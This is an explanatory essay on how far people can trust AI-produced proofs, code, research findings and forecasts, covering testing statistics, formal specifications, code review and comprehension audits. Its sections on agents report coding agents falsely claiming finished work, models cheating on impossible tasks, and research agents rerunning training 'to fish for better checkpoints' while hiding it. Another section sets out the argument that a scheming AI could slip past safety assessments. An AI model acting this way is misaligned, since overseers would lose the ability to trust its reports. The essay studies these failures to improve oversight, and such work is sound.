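De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this checking misses the purpose of a proof, which must be intelligible and shareable. They say that a person who has followed a proof no longer has to take anybody's word for the theorem, since in principle anyone can check the steps alone. In their view, nobody can follow seventeen million lines of code this way, and the code doesn't convey the ideas that mathematicians would use to build further results. They admit that human proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but they say the community catches these over time by reading and discussing proofs in public.

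Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had made a similar case in 1979, in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs". They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. Nobody would do this with a long formal verification of a program, they said, because it is too dull, so it could never earn the same trust. The dispute over the four-colour theorem was still fresh when they wrote. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had shown in 1976 that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases that no person could work through. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that this brought something like experiment into mathematics.

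Computer-checked proofs that no one can read draw two complaints, one about trust and one about insight, and the first has become less convincing. De Millo and colleagues assumed that nobody can rely on a verification that nobody reads. When Hales submitted the original proof of the Kepler conjecture to a journal, the referees gave up after several years and reported that they were 99 percent certain. The formal proof completed the check that this social process had not. Hales values mathematics for its consistency and for its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization", and a machine check is an improvement by that standard.

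On 20 November, the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written for human readers. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. The readable prose made the draft easier to discuss, but nobody could certify it in a day.

In an essay, Friedman defends a subtler version of the worry about trust. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and does not claim to know a result without having studied it personally. This authority is unusual, though, because anyone with a large enough machine can rerun the check. Few mathematicians could check a proof outside their own specialty unaided, except in the sense that they could also read 17 million lines in principle.

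The complaint that these proofs give little insight is much stronger, and defenders of formal proof mostly concede it. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected a desire to understand it and had little to do with doubts about its truth. Aaronson expects the Riemann proof to stand, but he also expects mathematicians to remain dissatisfied until they can explain and reconstruct its ideas themselves, which will probably take years.

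Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to explain the proof, with the help of three AI systems, and its second version appeared two days after the proof. The guide restates the argument in terms of classical number theory and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses. It does not prove any of the thirteen outright, and it takes some of its inputs directly from the Lean code.

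## Claims that a program is correct

A program is a mathematical object, so people can prove theorems about it as they do about prime numbers. But it also runs on a real machine, to do something that somebody wants. AI coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own, report many times a day that "the code works". If the program is supposed to sort a company's invoices by date, for example, that report can contain at least four claims.

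- It passes these tests. Anyone with the code and the tests can verify this by running them.
- It meets this specification. A formal proof that a trusted checker accepts can verify this for every possible list of invoices.
- It does what the user wanted. Only the user, or somebody who understands the user's needs, can judge this, and it may take weeks of use.
- It has no exploitable flaw. No single procedure verifies this. A proof can exclude particular kinds of flaw, and a skilled attacker can search for others, but a failed search leaves open that a better one would succeed.

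A program can satisfy one of these claims and fail the next, and an agent that writes "works" rarely specifies which one it means.

### What a run of passed tests shows

A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected output. What a pass implies about other inputs depends on how the tester chose the input.

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random from the same source. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 tests, this is 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or just under 5 percent, so a program with that failure rate would fail at least one test about 95 percent of the time. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because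 the bound is close to 3/*n*.

If a program passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in a thousand runs. A service that handles ten million requests a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. The bound also holds only for inputs like the tested ones. If the tester used lists of up to a hundred invoices, the tests provide little evidence about how the program handles a list of a million.

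The bound does not cover inputs that an attacker picks. A login check that accepted one secret 64-bit number in place of any password would pass any test run of practical length, but anyone who knew the number could log in every time.

Most real tests are not random samples anyway. Programmers write them by hand for the cases they think of, and both the choice and the expected answers can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that people had screened for fairness. When researchers strengthened those tests, 2,682 of 14,446 AI-written patches that had passed the originals failed, or 18.6 percent, by the count of Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*

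Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work because it lacks a detail that was not in the task description, while others let incomplete work pass. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation that other developers use the benchmark.

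### What a proof adds

A program's formal specification usually has two parts. The precondition states what the program may assume about its input, and the postcondition states what must be true of its output. Verification tools such as Dafny, Verus and Lean turn the program and its specification into mathematical statements and check proofs of them. A successful proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, even one chosen by an attacker.

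The weak point is the specification. Suppose someone specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no elements that could be out of order. The checker correctly accepts the short proof of this.

A specification for a sorting program has to require that the output be in ascending order and contain each value exactly as many times as the input does. If the output only has to be in ascending order and as long as the input, the program can return a row of zeros. If it must also contain the same values as the input, the program can still turn 2, 2, 5 into 2, 5, 5. The full specification allows only one output for a list of numbers. When the program sorts invoices by date, however, two invoices with the same date can come in either order. The user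 may also have wanted the newest invoices first, which the specification rules out.

AI systems produce specifications with the same kind of hole. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. Using a method from an earlier paper, they also had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 Dafny programs for simple Python tasks, and the verifier accepted 99.1 percent. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved properties such as that they stop running, but not that their answers are right. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

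This result shows that "99 percent verified" can mean very little. It does not show that the model writes bad specifications, because the examples in its prompt contained no postconditions. The results from the team's own system, which rejects any program without a link to a specification, are more informative. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5 and 14.8 percent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. If those tests were correct, checking a few inputs caught errors that a proof over all inputs had missed, because the tests came from someone else's understanding of the task.

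People make these mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with handwritten specifications. They judged 80 of the specifications faulty, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In another 13 cases, the English description had a second reasonable reading, so an AI system could write a sound specification and still be marked wrong.

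Finding proofs has become much easier. On VERINA, a set of 189 verification tasks, the best result in the benchmark's original 2025 paper was 4.9 percent. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that a system built on Claude Fable 5 settled all 189, by proving either the claim or its negation. It also settled 597 of 600 tasks in a larger collection called NTP4VC, where nine of the claims turned out to be false. It proved 52.7 percent of a new and harder set of statements about Rust programs, within half an hour each. Proving claims about ordinary code is still far from automatic, but progress is rapid. However, a better prover does not fix a specification that states the wrong requirements.

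### When the running program differs from its model

A proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical description of it. If the description treats numbers as unlimited in size, it is easy to prove that the average of two positive numbers is positive. But on a machine that stores numbers in 32 bits and wraps around when they get too large, adding one billion to two billion gives −1,294,967,296, so halving the sum gives a negative average.

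Good tools include such limits in the description, and they are part of why the Rust statements are hard. But no description can include everything. Ganguly and colleagues prove statements about a Lean translation of each Rust program. Their evidence that the translation behaves like the original is that both gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs, so applying the proof to the running code still relies on testing.

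*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026), published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a case in which this link broke inside Lean itself. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and some of its functions exist twice, as a logical definition for use in proofs and as fast compiled code for running. The two versions didn't match for a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original. If a program had used this function to display a single character of a password, someone could have given a valid proof that it never displays more, yet an attacker who supplied a huge position could have read the whole password.

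Ilunga turned the mismatch into a contradiction. Lean's "native_decide" option lets a proof settle a question by running compiled code. Under ordinary evaluation the piece was empty, but in the compiled code it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". That contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel was not at fault. The option adds an axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, so the trick is visible in the printed list of axioms. Lean's developers fixed the part of the bug that affected memory safety about three hours after the report, and the rest within five days.

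A mathematician can avoid this risk by refusing any proof that uses the extra axiom, but a program's user cannot, because using the program means running the compiled code. Trail of Bits found the bug while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. The software's developers care more than most about correctness, so the bug is a reason to be cautious about claiming that an ordinary program has no exploitable flaw.

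### Whether reviewers catch what tests miss

Software teams usually use code review to judge whether a change does what people wanted. A colleague reads the proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it into the main code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared code review with automated tests in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. They would not have merged roughly half of those that passed the SWE-bench benchmark's tests. Some of these had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem.

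That figure already adjusts for the reviewers' own inconsistency. When METR gave them human-written changes that the same projects had already merged, they accepted only 68 percent. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback, and current models may do better.

Programmers seem to know that passing tests is not enough. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI-written refactor (a rewrite meant to leave behaviour unchanged) than a human one when both had passed the automated checks, and 21 were more willing. They may be less cautious in practice. Developers merged 73.5 percent of the agent-written refactors examined in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026). Many of these introduced new code-quality warnings, and some introduced security scanner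 findings that nobody visibly discussed.

AI reviewers are cheap, but they accept many wrong patches. Shen and colleagues gave 90 patches to three Claude 5.5 models, each at three levels of effort. All the patches had passed the benchmark's original tests, but stronger tests and a manual check found 55 of them wrong. The best model, Opus, accepted 67 percent of the wrong patches at low effort and 45 percent at high effort, for about nine cents a review on average. No other setting accepted a smaller share than 45 percent. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315. If one in six patches (about 17 percent) is wrong before review, about 11 percent of the patches accepted by a reviewer with these overall error rates would still be wrong.

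Some of these misses may not be the reviewer's mistakes. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. In those cases, the reviewer may have judged the patch against a different specification from the one the test is based on, and a better reviewer would not resolve that difference.

### Agents that report unfinished work as done

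Someone who delegates a long task to an AI agent often reads only its final report. The report mixes claims about the world ("the fix is in the pull request") with claims about the agent itself ("I ran all the tests"). The log of the agent's actions usually contains evidence about both kinds of claim, so outsiders can check the report against it.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162, or 37 percent. In a separate set of cases, where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the error, 69 percent of the faulty claims overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the result to the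 wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed, and the tests did not check for this.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of files that fitted easily within the models' capacity, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It then claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 percent. The researchers had adjusted the five tasks until the tasks provoked this behaviour, mostly while testing Claude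 Opus, so the rates do not apply to everyday work.

Admissions of failure look more dependable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to build or improve other agents, the record failed to support nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few reports, the error rate for such admissions could still be as high as about 14 percent by the rule of three. The pattern makes sense if training rewards work that looks finished, because an agent then gains nothing by falsely reporting failure.

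This kind of claim is among the easier ones to check because the log exists. A detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra found 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims when it could read the log, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were in fact false or unsupported. The detector can establish that the agent ran the tests and that they passed, but a reviewer still has to judge whether they were the right tests.

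### Review capacity and the revert rate

Reviewers have less time for each change as agents write more. The best evidence is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

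The company coped by having people review less. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, and people approved about half of pull requests without comment.

Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers use a revert to undo a change that causes trouble, so a rise would have been the usual warning sign. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

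This is evidence that the company did not start to merge code that visibly broke its product. If it had, customers would have complained whether or not anyone had reviewed the code, and reverts would have risen. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but add that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

A low revert rate is much weaker evidence that the code is correct. A defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose 10 percent of changes contain a defect, people notice half of the defects, and they revert 40 percent of the changes where they notice one. The revert rate is then 2 percent. If the defect rate doubles to 20 percent and people notice only a quarter of the defects, the revert rate is still 2 percent. At a company whose reviewers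 read less of the code, defects could plausibly become more common while people notice a smaller share of them. A low revert rate is almost no evidence that the code is free of exploitable flaws, because such a flaw can go unnoticed until someone attacks.

Experts could measure the rate of serious defects directly by closely examining a random sample of merged changes. If they found none in 300 changes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 percent on that rate. This would take 300 careful reviews from people who are already short of time, and it would cover only the defects they can recognise.

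## Claims about research findings

A program can meet its specification and still produce a false finding, because a finding is a claim about something outside the program. Suppose an AI system analyses stored blood samples and reports that a new test detects 95 percent of cases of early liver disease. Even if the code is correct, the samples may come from the wrong patients, or the conclusion may go further than the data allow.

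### The links of a research claim

A claim like this depends on six steps. Someone chooses a question, collects data, writes code to process the data, analyses the output, infers a conclusion and writes a summary. The table gives one way each step could fail in the liver example, and what could reveal the failure.

| Link | A possible failure | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The study compares very ill patients with healthy ones, but doctors need to find early disease | A specialist who knows how doctors would use the test |
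| Data | All the samples come from one hospital, or some do not exist | Collection records, or a fresh set of samples |
| Code | The program mixes up two columns | Tests, code review, or a second program written independently |
| Analysis | The system tried twenty cut-off values and reported the best one | A plan filed in advance, or a full log of the attempts |
| Inference | The result holds for hospital patients, but the paper extends it to everyone | An expert's judgment, or a study of the general population |
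| Summary | The abstract gives the 95 percent and leaves out the false alarms | A reader who compares it with the full results |

If each of the six links is sound 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, all six are sound in only about 74 percent of claims. If the code were guaranteed to be sound, that would rise to about 77 percent.

Assessing a study's question and inference depends mostly on expert judgment, and experts often disagree. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent a set of papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

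A reviewer who sees only the paper also has to trust that the experiments took place. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which presents a benchmark of open scientific problems for AI agents, warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. AI reviewers have the same problem. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the AI reviewer Stanford Agentic Reviewer cannot be trusted on its own, and that reviews that also use the files behind a paper reveal further failures.

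### What rerunning the code shows

Researchers often publish their code and data so that others can rerun the analysis. If the rerun gives the published numbers, those numbers came from that code and data, which rules out invented or mistyped results. But a rerun usually won't reveal a bug, because the same code makes the same mistake again. It also usually won't reveal a biased sample or a conclusion that is too broad.

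A rerun can also fail to reveal that someone picked the best of many attempts. Training an AI model involves random choices, so two runs of the same method give slightly different scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average, so a useless method can look like an improvement. Testing the saved model from the best run will confirm its score. The apparent gain disappears only when someone trains new models from scratch and counts all their scores.

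### Two tests of AI researchers

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving a new kind of data. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of credit for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. Members of the original research teams then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

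The graders rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering except for one software fault that the researchers had to repair, and they supplied code that reproduced every result. The graders objected to the reasoning and to the use of small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Rerunning the code would have confirmed that the experiments failed without revealing that the conclusion did not follow from them.

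The agents' own AI reviewer had raised many of the same objections and never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were poor, the study cannot show whether the stricter AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

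Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. Another run on the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same faults.

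*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a numerical target. The research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised processors and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. This technique came from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

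Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure was 15 percent when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

The write-ups by Fable 5 and Sol both made the work look better than it was. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation raise their scores. According to the logs, both recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups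 also described their techniques at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so someone who checked them sentence by sentence might have found nothing wrong.

Newer models had an easier task, because their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing the human technique, but it still fell short of the original, and its write-up did not mention the reimplementation. The weakness may extend beyond inventing techniques. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

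People could still judge the results in both experiments, because the graders had spent months on the same questions and Epoch had a human solution for comparison. *Into the Unknown* points out that benchmarks for AI researchers usually depend on a reference answer that exists only because a human has already done the work. Results are harder to check when no human has answered the question.

### The argument that AI-made safety research could mislead

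*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a case where nobody has the answer. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. One plan is for each generation of AI systems to do this research for the next. The paper's argument has four premises and assumes that the AI systems doing the research are not "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims of their own.

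1. The research must produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next system is scheming. The estimate has to be accurate, and it has to be low enough to justify releasing the system.
2. Producing the estimate takes judgments that are hard to check and that people systematically get wrong. Researchers cannot release a possibly dangerous system to see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty in tests, and judge how much these reveal. They also have to combine many findings whose errors may be related.
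3. Errors in AI-made research will be harder to catch than errors in human research.
4. Later work will not correct the errors in time, because a developer who trusts a wrong assessment may release a dangerous system first.

If all four are true, well-meaning AI researchers and careful human reviewers could together conclude that a dangerous system is safe.

Some alignment research is easier to check than the second premise suggests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems that have public benchmarks, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, to longer test conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger.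 A benchmark determined which methods worked, so no reviewer had to be persuaded. But someone still has to judge whether a model that does well on these tests will be honest when it has more to gain from lying, which is the kind of judgment that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

Mistakes in alignment research are less likely to be correctable than mistakes in most other research. Physicists believed for decades in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. If the liver test did not work, doctors would eventually notice that it was missing cases. Patients would suffer in the meantime, but doctors could still withdraw the test. If researchers wrongly assessed a sufficiently powerful AI system, they might have no chance to correct the mistake.

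The third premise applies to AI-made research in any field. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons for it: optimisation pressure, unfamiliar mistakes, arguments that humans cannot follow, and related errors.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the systems learn to avoid errors that people notice. The errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss, and reviewers will probably miss them too.

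Suppose that 100 of 1,000 results are wrong and that reviewers accept every correct result. If they catch 90 percent of the errors, they accept 910 results, of which 10 are wrong, or 1.1 percent. If the errors are in places where reviewers catch only 30 percent of them, they accept 970 results, of which 70 are wrong, or 7.2 percent. The rejection rate also falls from 9 percent to 3 percent, so the research appears to have improved.

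This calculation assumes that the number of errors stays at 100. Suppose 86 of the original errors were obvious and reviewers caught all of them, while 14 were subtle and reviewers caught 4. If training removes the obvious errors and adds no others, reviewers still miss 10, and about 1.0 percent of accepted results are wrong. Optimisation pressure therefore does harm only if it replaces obvious errors with subtle ones. That can happen when disguising a problem is easier for a system than solving it and earns the same approval.

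There is some evidence that AI systems cheat on tasks or misreport their results. The models in Epoch's test could not find a technique that worked well, so they raised their scores in a way that their write-ups mostly left out. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of attempts. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the experiments failed, and reported negative results. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five.

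These studies can only count errors that somebody noticed. To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need cases where they know the right answer and the reviewers do not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-specialists work that a specialist can grade, or using finished research projects whose results the AI system has not seen.

### Unfamiliar mistakes and related errors

AI agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. Most of the faults in the two rejected papers were ones that human researchers also commit, such as hand-picking data and generalising too far. But David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called some of the choices "bizarre". Reviewers can learn to look for a strange mistake after seeing it a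 few times, so this problem is less worrying with a model that people have used for a year than with one released last week.

Neither experiment produced an argument that no human can follow, and such arguments are a problem for the future. People could refuse to rely on them, but they would have to do without the results, and a competitor might be less cautious.

The fourth reason is that AI researchers built on the same model have the same weights (the numbers learned in training) and the same training data, so their errors are likely to be related. Suppose a safety team starts with even odds that a system is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that a safe system always passes and a scheming system passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all ten tests share a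 faulty assumption, in which case a scheming system would pass them all. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 17 percent, and more papers that make the same assumption would barely reduce it.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that AI systems doing research might share more assumptions than human researchers do. Two agents built on the same model failed in similar ways on unrelated questions, and so did an agent built on another company's model. This is only a handful of runs, but it is a reason to doubt that using a different developer's model for a second opinion makes the errors independent. AI systems that judge research can also share errors.

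### What comprehension audits would measure

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that AI systems can produce far more research than people, which means more errors in total and less time to look for each one. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for signs of this in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments that human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell by more than half, to 36 percent of the 2024 rate for changes with traceable AI use and 46 percent for other changes. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but longer and more repetitive changes could also lower the number of comments per line.

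AI agents already write code and run experiments at AI companies, but people still judge which results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test whether those people understand the work they approve. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and last perhaps 90 minutes. Staff could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

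The auditors would expect a team to understand the design, code and research process thoroughly, and to know the findings and analysis well. At least one person on the team would have to be able to answer questions on each important point. Nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can. If a team failed, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team had learned what it was missing.

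Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with an invented case in which a team has built a program that ranks trained models and passes the best one on to other teams. At a meeting, the team leader explains the design well but wrongly says that the ranking leaves out any training run that stops early. The code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has ever happened, even though all the code passed its tests and a person reviewed every change.

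Auditors would examine only a random sample of the work. If a tenth of contributions would fail an audit, 22 audits have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only a twentieth would fail, 45 audits would be needed for the same chance. Samples of this size are enough to detect that a company's staff have widely lost track of their research, but they would probably miss a single badly understood experiment.

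A pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. These estimates exclude training the auditors and giving them access to the company's systems. Nobody has run such a pilot yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if one found no gaps, they could not tell from the pilot whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were bad at finding gaps.

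The audits would test whether people understand a finding, which they can do even if it is wrong. Under the proposed rules, errors of scientific judgment do not fail an audit. In another invented case, an engineer gets a strange result, repeats the test with a new random seed, and reports the second result but cannot justify discarding the first. The engineer passes, with a recommendation to analyse errors more rigorously. By the same rules, a supervisor could also pass if they could explain every step of the rejected paper on tables, including the step from a few failed signals to the conclusion that none could work.

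## Long-range forecasts

AI systems will give a precise probability for a war, a famine or a new technology in 2060, although nobody can test such a forecast for decades. People can test a research finding by repeating the experiment, and they know how to test probabilities for events a month away.

### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome rarely refutes a probability. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. Over many forecasts, though, one can count how often the predicted events happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

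Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten, and a forecaster who knows the local climate says "30 percent" every morning. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day.

Forecasters also get better Brier scores if they can tell the wet days from the dry ones. The score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The forecaster who says 30 percent every day gets 0.49 on each of the three wet days and 0.09 on each of the seven dry ones, for an average of 0.21. A second forecaster who says 80 percent on the wet days and 10 percent on the dry ones gets 0.04 on each wet day and 0.01 on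 each dry one, for an average of 0.019.

Forecasters also get their best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Saying 90 percent to sound decisive, or 50 percent to sound cautious, raises the expected score to 0.25.

None of these scores can be calculated until the outcome is known. Many old predictions can never be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, examined historical long-range forecasts and found that they were often too imprecise to judge. Even a precise forecast can become uncheckable, for example if a government agency stops collecting the statistic it refers to.

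### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose an AI system picks the likelier answer to each of a series of yes-or-no questions, and its developer says that it is right 80 percent of the time. A sceptic thinks the figure is 70 percent. They agree on a test that a 70 percent system would pass at most 5 percent of the time, and that a true 80 percent system would pass 80 percent of the time. The standard formula for the number of questions is

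*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7))² ≈ 119,

where 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. With 120 questions, the 70 percent system gets 84 right on average, the 80 percent system gets 96, and the pass mark is 93.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about the distant future often aren't. A hundred forecasts about jobs, energy use and elections in 2060 might all depend on how AI develops. If the average correlation between the system's successes is 0.1, 120 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

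A forecasting tournament on events a few weeks away can collect 120 outcomes in a season. The outcomes of forecasts about 2060 won't be known for more than thirty years, and by then the system that made the forecasts will be long obsolete and most of the decisions that relied on them will be irreversible. Ten-year forecasts have a milder form of the same problem, because developers replace their models within months and nobody will still be using a system by the time it has a ten-year track record.

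Researchers could test long-range forecasts without waiting decades by training a model only on text from before 2000, asking it about the following 25 years and scoring its answers today. But any later text that slipped into the training data would give away answers, and the result might not apply to current models, which are trained on far more text.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

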